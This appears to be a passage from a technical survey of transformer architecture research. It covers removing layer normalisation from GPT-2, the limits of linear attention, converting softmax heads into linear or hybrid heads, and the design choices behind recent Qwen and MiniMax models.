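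The altered model's vectors are also more similar in length. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600, several times that of other tokens. In the altered model it stays between about 300 and 500. The penalty on differences in σ causes part of this change, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without the penalty. A constant scale is therefore a better approximation for the altered model than for the original. Attention sinks fell only from 55% of heads to 45%, so most of them do not depend on an unusually long first vector.

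*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) traces the overconfidence to removing the last normalisation. Doubling the final vector has no effect if the model normalises it afterwards, but without normalisation it doubles every logit. If the correct token's logit is 2 higher than that of the only alternative, doubling both reduces the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. Training therefore keeps lengthening the vectors that produce correct predictions, which makes the model increasingly confident.

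Kanavalau and colleagues removed normalisation from all chosen layers together, by blending it with a linear map whose share grew gradually from 0 to 1. They also added a penalty that keeps the final vector near a fixed length. On the unfiltered Pile, their GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.53 when they kept the last normalisation and 2.65 when they removed it too, so the extreme losses of the earlier XL model are avoidable. Keeping the last normalisation was more stable in their experiments, but it makes direct logit attribution inexact.

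### Which keys a head can select

Because scores are dot products, a key that lies between other keys can never score highest. If the keys are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the highest score goes to 3 for a positive query and to 1 for a negative one, but never to 2. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, prove this for any number of dimensions. They note that normalisation solves the problem by giving all vectors the same length, so a query that points in the same direction as a key gives that key the highest score.

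One study trained a four-layer language model with eight-dimensional vectors. Without layer normalisation's rescaling, the model had a higher loss, and between 32% and 51% of the vectors entering each attention layer were unselectable, meaning that no query could give them the highest attention score. With rescaling, every vector was selectable. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, which makes every vector orthogonal to (1, 1, …, 1), so a query in that direction gives all tokens equal scores. On a task that requires counting tokens, a small model without mean subtraction needed three times as many training steps.

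Brody and colleagues report that these effects are less evident in larger models, and a rough calculation suggests why. A random Gaussian vector in 64 dimensions, the size of a GPT-2 key, has a length of about 8, while the furthest that any of 1,000 others extends in its direction is about 3.2. Attention can therefore select it without rescaling. In eight dimensions its length is about 2.8, so it can easily lie between the others. Real keys are less evenly spread than random ones, which makes unselectable keys somewhat more likely than this calculation suggests.

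Equal lengths also don't guarantee that a head in a large model can select every vector. A GPT-2 head reads only 64 dimensions of a stream that has at least 768, and vectors of equal length can have projections of unequal length. For example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) all have length 1, but a head that reads only the first entry gets 1, 0 and −1, and can never select the 0 because it lies between the other two.

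The removal experiments are consistent with this. Baroni and colleagues saw only small jumps in loss when they removed normalisation from queries and keys, and Heimersheim found the values more sensitive to its removal. However, the altered models learned to keep vector lengths similar, so they may have preserved whatever benefit equal lengths bring.

### Models built without normalisation

Other researchers train models with a replacement for normalisation. Dynamic Tanh, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies tanh(αx) to each entry separately, with a learned α. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) uses a similar S-shaped function and reports better results than layer normalisation on images, speech and DNA. *LENS* (2026) replaces the softmax as well. Dynamic Tanh removes the shared scale that links the entries of a vector, but the contributions of different components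 to an entry still do not add. With α = 1, two components that each write 1 into an entry together give tanh(2) = 0.96, while tanh(1) + tanh(1) is 1.52. Separating the components' contributions is therefore not much easier in these models.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed normalisation so that a computer program could prove what a circuit does. The model was about as large as GPT-2 small but used sparsemax, a relative of softmax that gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero. Removing all 25 normalisations raised the loss by 0.0087. The true increase may be larger, because the removal took 5,000 extra training steps that the comparison model did not receive.

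Somani then replaced attention heads with short programs that a person can read, and proved that the resulting circuit chooses the right closing quotation mark on 1,280 prompts. He stresses that the proof covers this altered model, not the original. The difference matters because, in an earlier attempt with a tiny model of about 8,000 parameters, fine-tuning after he installed the programs restored the model's behaviour, but the model had learned to bypass them.

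Loss alone would not have revealed that bypass, and the small losses in the GPT-2 experiments cannot rule out similar changes. Baroni and colleagues describe their models' internals as similar to the originals' but advise caution in using one to study the other. Anyone who finds a circuit in a GPT-2 without normalisation can repeat the ablations in the original, letting the normalisation scale vary, before claiming that the original uses the circuit.

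## Replacing softmax heads with linear ones in language models

Researchers have tried to remove the softmax from trained language models, much as GPT-2 can learn to work without layer normalisation. They replace the model's softmax heads with linear ones, retrain it briefly, and compare its scores before and after. They usually aim to process long texts with less computation, but the results also measure how much of a softmax head's work a linear head can take over. These experiments convert every layer, whereas von Oswald and colleagues replaced one layer at a time in toy regression models.

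### Fitting a linear head to a softmax head

The replacement heads are kernelized, although their developers call them linear. Training fits each head's feature map φ to the softmax head it replaces. Hedgehog (Zhang, Bhatia et al., 2024) trains φ to make the new head's attention weights match the old head's. LoLCATs (Zhang, Arora et al., 2024) matches the heads' outputs instead, which saves memory because a text of n tokens has about n² attention weights per head but only n outputs.

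LoLCATs has two steps. The first trains only the feature maps φ on ordinary text and keeps the original weights fixed. Every head computes its softmax output and its linear output from the same queries, keys and values, and training reduces the squared difference between the two outputs. Each layer passes its softmax output to the next, so errors do not build up across layers. In Llama 3 8B, the feature maps add 16.8 million weights, about 0.2% of the model.

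In the second step, the linear heads replace the softmax heads, and the model trains on next-token prediction. This step uses LoRA, which trains only small corrections to the query, key, value and output matrices, each the product of two thin matrices. The two steps together used 40 million tokens, while Llama 3 8B originally trained on 15 trillion.

The two steps work better together than either does alone. In one of the first two models that Zhang and colleagues tested, perplexity was 2,448 right after the softmax heads were replaced with linear ones that had untrained feature maps. The first step alone lowered it to 61, the second alone to 9.0, and both together to 3.9.

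### Spikiness and monotonicity

*Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Hedgehog team found earlier feature maps failed to reproduce two properties of softmax. These are spikiness, or sharp selection, and monotonicity, which means that a token with a higher score always gets a higher weight.

A map can lack both. For example, in one dimension, a query of −1 and keys of −1 and 1 give scores of 1 and −1.

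| Head | Weight on key −1 (score 1) | Weight on key 1 (score −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| elu + 1 as a feature map | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Features eˣ and e⁻ˣ | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Features e²ˣ and e⁻²ˣ | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The elu + 1 map of Katharopoulos and colleagues favours the wrong key, because it gives every positive key a larger feature than every negative one, whatever the query is. The last two rows use the form of the Hedgehog map, which is

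φ(x) = [exp(Wx), exp(−Wx)]

The second half lets a negative query match a negative key, and a larger W makes the attention weights spikier. The Performer uses similar exponential features but draws their directions at random, which causes large errors for strong matches. Hedgehog learns the directions from the queries and keys that occur in text.

Benfeghoul and colleagues tested how much the choice of function matters. They fitted purely linear heads to Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, without fine-tuning afterwards, and averaged the model's accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

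| Function in the feature map | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Exponential, divided by its sum over the features | 46.9% |
| Exponential | 46.1% |
| ReLU | 36.1% |
| elu + 1 | 35.1% |
| None | 34.8% |
| (All attention switched off) | 34.4% |
| (Original softmax model) | 68.3% |

Only the exponential maps did much better than no attention, and even they recovered barely more than a third of the difference between no attention and the original model.

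Zhang and colleagues found that linear heads reproduced a softmax head's output less accurately when its weights were concentrated on fewer tokens. When they trained all layers jointly, the error in later layers was up to 200 times that in earlier ones. They therefore trained small blocks of layers separately, and could not produce a usable conversion of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without doing this.

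### Scores before and after

To reduce these errors, Zhang and colleagues kept softmax in each head of their final design for a sliding window of the 64 most recent tokens, and used linear attention for all older tokens. The computation per head still grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

The table gives its score on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and its average over five other benchmarks of common sense and elementary science. The last row is for a conversion without the window.

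| Model | Five benchmarks, before | Five benchmarks, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 74.4 | 74.5 | 62.4 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.1 | 74.2 | 66.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.1 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.2 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, linear heads only | 73.1 | 62.0 | 66.6 | 24.2 |

The hybrids roughly match the originals on the five benchmarks but lose 11 to 14 points on MMLU, where the purely linear model does no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues report closing 78% of the MMLU gap for the two largest models, but their baseline is a conversion that skipped the first step and scored only 29% and 34%. The small gains over the originals may come from the training data, since the tests on the two smaller models used 50,000 examples of instructions and answers.

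An ablation in *LoLCATs* had already hinted that most of the converted model's performance came from the window. Using only linear heads, the converted Llama 3 8B scored 23.8% on MMLU with or without the first step. Adding the window raised this to 45.8% without the first step and 52.8% with it. The ablation did not include a model with only the window.

### Hybrids that ignore their linear part

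Benfeghoul and colleagues made that comparison by reimplementing the method with a fixed half-and-half mix of the two parts, then switching off one part at a time in the finished models. They also switched off each part in a converted Llama-3.1-8B that Zhang and colleagues had released. The figures are averages over the same six benchmarks.

| Active parts | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, released weights |
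| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original softmax heads | 68.3 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| Window and linear part | 65.5 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| Window only | 65.6 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Linear part only | 34.8 | 33.6 | 34.0 |
| No attention | 34.4 | 34.2 | 33.9 |

Removing the linear part did not lower scores in two of the three models. The row for the linear part alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because in this design the linear part normally handles only tokens older than the window, so it was never trained to handle all the tokens. In the released model, the linear part raised the score on MMLU by 3 points but lowered it by 4 on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

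Good benchmark scores hid the problem because a hybrid gets one score for both parts, and the benchmarks rarely require information from distant tokens. Many of the questions are only a sentence or two long, so the window covers most or all of the text. Even on longer prompts, a model need not use its linear part, because each layer's window can carry information 63 positions further, which lets 32 layers reach about 2,000 tokens back.

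Benfeghoul and colleagues traced the cause to the first training step. When they trained the window and the linear part together to match the full softmax output, the linear part alone then scored 35.4%, compared with 34.4% for no attention. When they trained the linear part alone on the same target, it scored 47.2%. Presumably, the window can reproduce so much of the output that little error remains for the linear part to learn from. They also cite Liger, another conversion method, whose own ablation showed that the window alone did about as well as the hybrid.

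They propose three remedies. The first trains the linear heads without a window and adds the window only when the model is in use. The second trains the linear heads alone and then fine-tunes the hybrid very briefly, because longer fine-tuning makes it rely on the window again. The third switches off the window at random during training, 90% of the time at first and 50% later. All three recovered over 95% of the original scores, and with the third, the window alone did clearly worse than the whole hybrid. But they tested these models on the same short questions, so it is unclear how well the linear heads handle distant text.

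### Copying weights between image classifiers

*Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies which weights of an image classifier can be reused when its softmax attention is replaced with linear attention. The researchers copied some of the weights of DeiT, a vision transformer with softmax heads, into transformers that each used one of five kinds of linear attention. They initialized the remaining weights randomly and trained the whole network on labelled images. In some runs, they also penalized differences between the new model's attention outputs and the original's. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for heads with a ReLU feature map. The original softmax model scores 81.8%.

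| Weights copied | Without matching outputs | With matching outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.5 | 79.4 |
| Queries, keys and values | 75.6 | 79.9 |
| MLPs | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| All | 80.8 | 82.0 |

Copying only the attention weights worked slightly worse than starting from scratch, while copying the MLPs brought most of the benefit. Qin and colleagues explain that a copied MLP computes the same function, whereas copied query and key matrices are used in a different formula. They conclude that attention weights are specific to one kind of attention, and that a new model has to learn the heads' behaviour from the heads' outputs.

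Copied attention may also have failed, as the paper notes, because its matrices receive vectors from randomly initialised layers, which are nothing like the inputs they were trained on. Copying the same matrices into a new softmax transformer with random MLPs would separate the two causes. When the MLPs were also copied, the copied attention weights added 0.6 points, so they are of some use to a linear head.

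These results concern only outputs. A ReLU map worked well here after hundreds of training passes over the images, but in Mistral-7B, where the other weights stayed fixed, it scored barely better than using no attention. So a network can evidently learn to solve a task with linear heads that could not have stood in for its original softmax heads.

### How much one matrix can hold

Linear heads also have a limit that no training method can remove. If the keys that go into the matrix S have 64 dimensions, at most 64 of them can be linearly independent. Any further key is a weighted sum of the others, such as

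k₆₅ = c₁k₁ + … + c₆₄k₆₄

When the 65th key is a linear combination of the first 64, the head's output for it is Sk₆₅ = c₁Sk₁ + … + c₆₄Sk₆₄. The outputs for the first 64 keys therefore determine the output for the 65th, and the head cannot store an independent value for it. This holds for any matrix S, however the head updates it. The same limit applies to a kernelized head, with the number of features in place of the key dimension, because dividing by the normalizing sum only rescales the output.

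A language model can tolerate some error, though, because it only has to distinguish the right token from the wrong ones. If the keys and values are random 64-dimensional unit vectors, a rough calculation suggests that a raw linear head can store about 150 pairs before some wrong token in a vocabulary of 50,000 typically matches the head's output better than the right one does. Different heads can also store different parts of the text.

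A linear head can copy only a limited amount of text exactly, because its memory has a fixed size. If that memory is a 64-by-64 matrix with 16 bits per entry, it holds 65,536 bits. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so the head cannot store more than about 4,200 random tokens. A softmax head avoids this limit because its memory grows with the text.

Experimental results are consistent with these limits. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) reviews earlier studies of state space models, which also compress the past into a fixed-size state. Jelassi and colleagues showed in theory and in experiments that these models have difficulty copying text exactly. Arora and colleagues studied a related family, gated-convolution models, and found that associative recall (finding what went with a key earlier in the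 text) explains most of the performance gap between them and attention.

### The heads that gather and retrieve

Bick and colleagues looked for the individual heads behind this difference. They focused on MMLU, where state space models do unexpectedly badly. On MMLU, the model must give the letter of the right option, so it has to find the answer in the prompt and then retrieve its label. The other benchmarks compare the probabilities of whole answers, which doesn't require this lookup.

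Llama-3.1-8B uses two kinds of head to answer multiple-choice questions. A gather head collects the content of each option at the line break that ends it. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the last position of the prompt to the line break of the right option and passes on the content collected there. To show how few heads this takes, Bick and colleagues removed all the layers after the 18th, and all but one head in each of the last two remaining layers.

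| Heads left in the last two layers | MMLU | Knowledge benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One gather head and one aggregate head | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Aggregate head only | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Gather head only | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Removing either head reduced MMLU accuracy to chance and left the knowledge benchmarks unchanged. The drop was this large partly because the pruned model has no other heads to compensate. Bick and colleagues also tested the full model's recall from a made-up dictionary of 20 entries. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

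Two state space models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B, used the same two stages, but their heads spread their attention over neighbouring tokens. One aggregate head was enough for the pruned Llama to reach 98% of its MMLU score, while Llamba needed two to reach 95% of its own and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%. This is some evidence that the mechanism transfers between the two architectures, although the state space models carry it out less precisely.

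Bick and colleagues came close to testing the conversion of single heads. They trained a state space layer to imitate each layer of Llama-3.1-8B separately, then combined the new layers. The resulting model scored 64% on the knowledge benchmarks, against 69% for the original, but only 33% on MMLU, against 67%. They then restored one original layer at a time. Most restorations had no effect or made performance worse, but restoring layer 17 raised MMLU to 50%. Restoring just one aggregate head in that layer raised it to 44%, and restoring two raised it to the same 50%.

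Two softmax heads thus recovered half of what the model had lost on MMLU. Bick and colleagues conclude that the whole gap lies in a few heads, but this result doesn't fully support that, because half the gap remained. Their account does fit the LoLCATs conversions, which lost 11 to 14 points on MMLU but almost nothing on benchmarks that don't require answering with a letter.

Models that mix both kinds of layer from the start use their softmax heads for retrieval. Zamba2-7B has six state space layers for every attention layer. Bick and colleagues disabled attention from the last position in nine of its softmax heads that matter for MMLU (one passage of the paper says six). MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge benchmarks stayed at about 70%. The state space layers were intact but could not take over the task. These heads were chosen for their importance, so the drop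 does not show how much an average softmax head contributes.

### What deployed linear layers add

Large models released since 2025 mix the two kinds of layer in a similar way, but their linear layers are more elaborate than the ones that theorists analyse. The simplest addition is a decay gate, which shrinks the old matrix before each new entry:

Sₙ = γₙ Sₙ₋₁ + vₙkₙᵀ

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives this formula for layers whose decay varies from token to token. Lightning Attention, an older design, uses a fixed decay factor γ for each head. If γ is 0.99, the decay reduces a token's contribution to 37% of its original strength after 100 further tokens and to 0.004% after 1,000.

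The other addition is the delta rule, which corrects the matrix instead of only adding to it. For each token, the head looks up what the matrix currently returns for the new key and writes only the difference from the new value:

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + βₙ (vₙ − Sₙ₋₁kₙ) kₙᵀ

Here βₙ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the same unit-length key appears twice, first with the value 3 and then with 5. A plain linear head returns 8 for that key, while the delta rule with β = 1 returns 5.

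The bracketed term is a prediction error, and the whole update is a gradient step on ½‖Skₙ − vₙ‖². A delta-rule layer therefore performs gradient descent by design. Dai and colleagues' argument about GPT models lacked this comparison of a prediction with a target. But the targets here are still the head's own values, not the labels in a prompt.

Theorems about plain linear heads do not automatically apply to these layers. The delta rule multiplies the old matrix by a factor that depends on the new key, so the output is no longer a polynomial of degree three in the token vectors, and it depends on the order of the tokens. Gates and corrections help control what a head keeps, but they do not raise the limit of 64 independent keys.

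### Released models and their ratios

A ratio of three linear layers to one softmax layer has become common. Alibaba Cloud says that 75% of the layers in its 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next are Gated DeltaNet layers, which combine a decay gate with the delta rule, and 25% use standard attention. The model's softmax heads also have output gates, which removed most attention sinks in experiments by Qiu and colleagues. The Hugging Face overview *Qwen3.5* gives roughly the same ratio for the model's 397-billion-parameter successor.

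A newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and 12 layers of what Alibaba calls Qwen Sparse Attention, according to SemiAnalysis. Its linear heads have 128 dimensions, so each can store at most 128 keys without interference between them.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another 3:1 hybrid, which uses Kimi Delta Attention. Like Gated DeltaNet, this layer follows the delta rule, but it has a separate decay for each row of the matrix instead of one for the whole head. In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, the finer decay lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points.

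Alibaba Cloud states that the 3:1 mix consistently outperforms models with only one kind of layer. That is a developer's claim about its own product, and it does not show what the linear layers contribute to long texts. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) reports that hybrids handled texts beyond their training length better when each linear layer could use only about the last 4,000 tokens. The paper attributes this to the decay factors, which multiply over distances that did not occur in training. In those models, at least, giving the linear layers access to very distant text made performance worse, and the softmax layers could handle that text alone.

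### MiniMax's return to full softmax attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax alternated Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, with softmax layers in its earlier model MiniMax-Text-01, but its M2 model uses softmax in every layer. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) states that no efficient variant reliably matched full attention in production across reasoning, coding and agentic tasks.

The difference had again not shown up on standard benchmarks. The hybrid seemed to match full attention on MMLU and on tests of mathematics, reasoning and long texts, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires several connected steps. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, recounts in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the team then built tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it appeared to catch up. They did not know whether success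 on those tests would carry over to still larger models, or what other weaknesses the tests missed.

Other reasons were practical. Sun writes that linear attention is far more sensitive to low numerical precision, and that the company had serious precision problems when it trained an earlier model by reinforcement learning. Software for linear layers was less mature, and many of these layers spend so much time moving data that much of a chip's computing power goes unused. The new layers would also have to let a service reuse stored computations when many requests begin with the same text. Sun thinks all these problems are solvable. In the October 2025 version of the post, MiniMax (2025) says it is still working on efficient attention.

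The two companies' reports do not directly contradict each other, because MiniMax mainly used a fixed decay without the delta rule, while Alibaba used both gates and delta-rule corrections. Neither report compares the two designs on the same data and difficult tasks, so it is unclear whether Alibaba's better layers would have removed the deficit MiniMax found in multi-hop reasoning.

MiniMax also tried to convert M2 partway through training by limiting some of its softmax attention to a sliding window. Performance fell noticeably as texts got longer, even after further training on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Sun attributes this to retrieval and induction heads forming early in training and hardly changing afterwards. This experiment involved no linear heads, but it suggests why converting a finished model may be harder than training a hybrid from the start, where retrieval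 heads can form in the layers that keep full attention.

One could identify the important heads and leave them unchanged, but Sun considers it nearly impossible to find them all by hand. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) automates the choice for whole layers. It gives each layer a learned gate between full and linear attention, trains the gates on artificial retrieval tasks, and uses them to choose which layers keep full attention. The converted model still needs distillation and fine-tuning on long texts. Most other conversion methods also need at least one of these steps, according to the survey of related work in *ET* (2026).

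VentureBeat reported that MiniMax announced a sparse attention mechanism for its next model, M3. Sparse attention usually applies softmax to a selection of the earlier tokens, which reduces computation without compressing the context into a single matrix.
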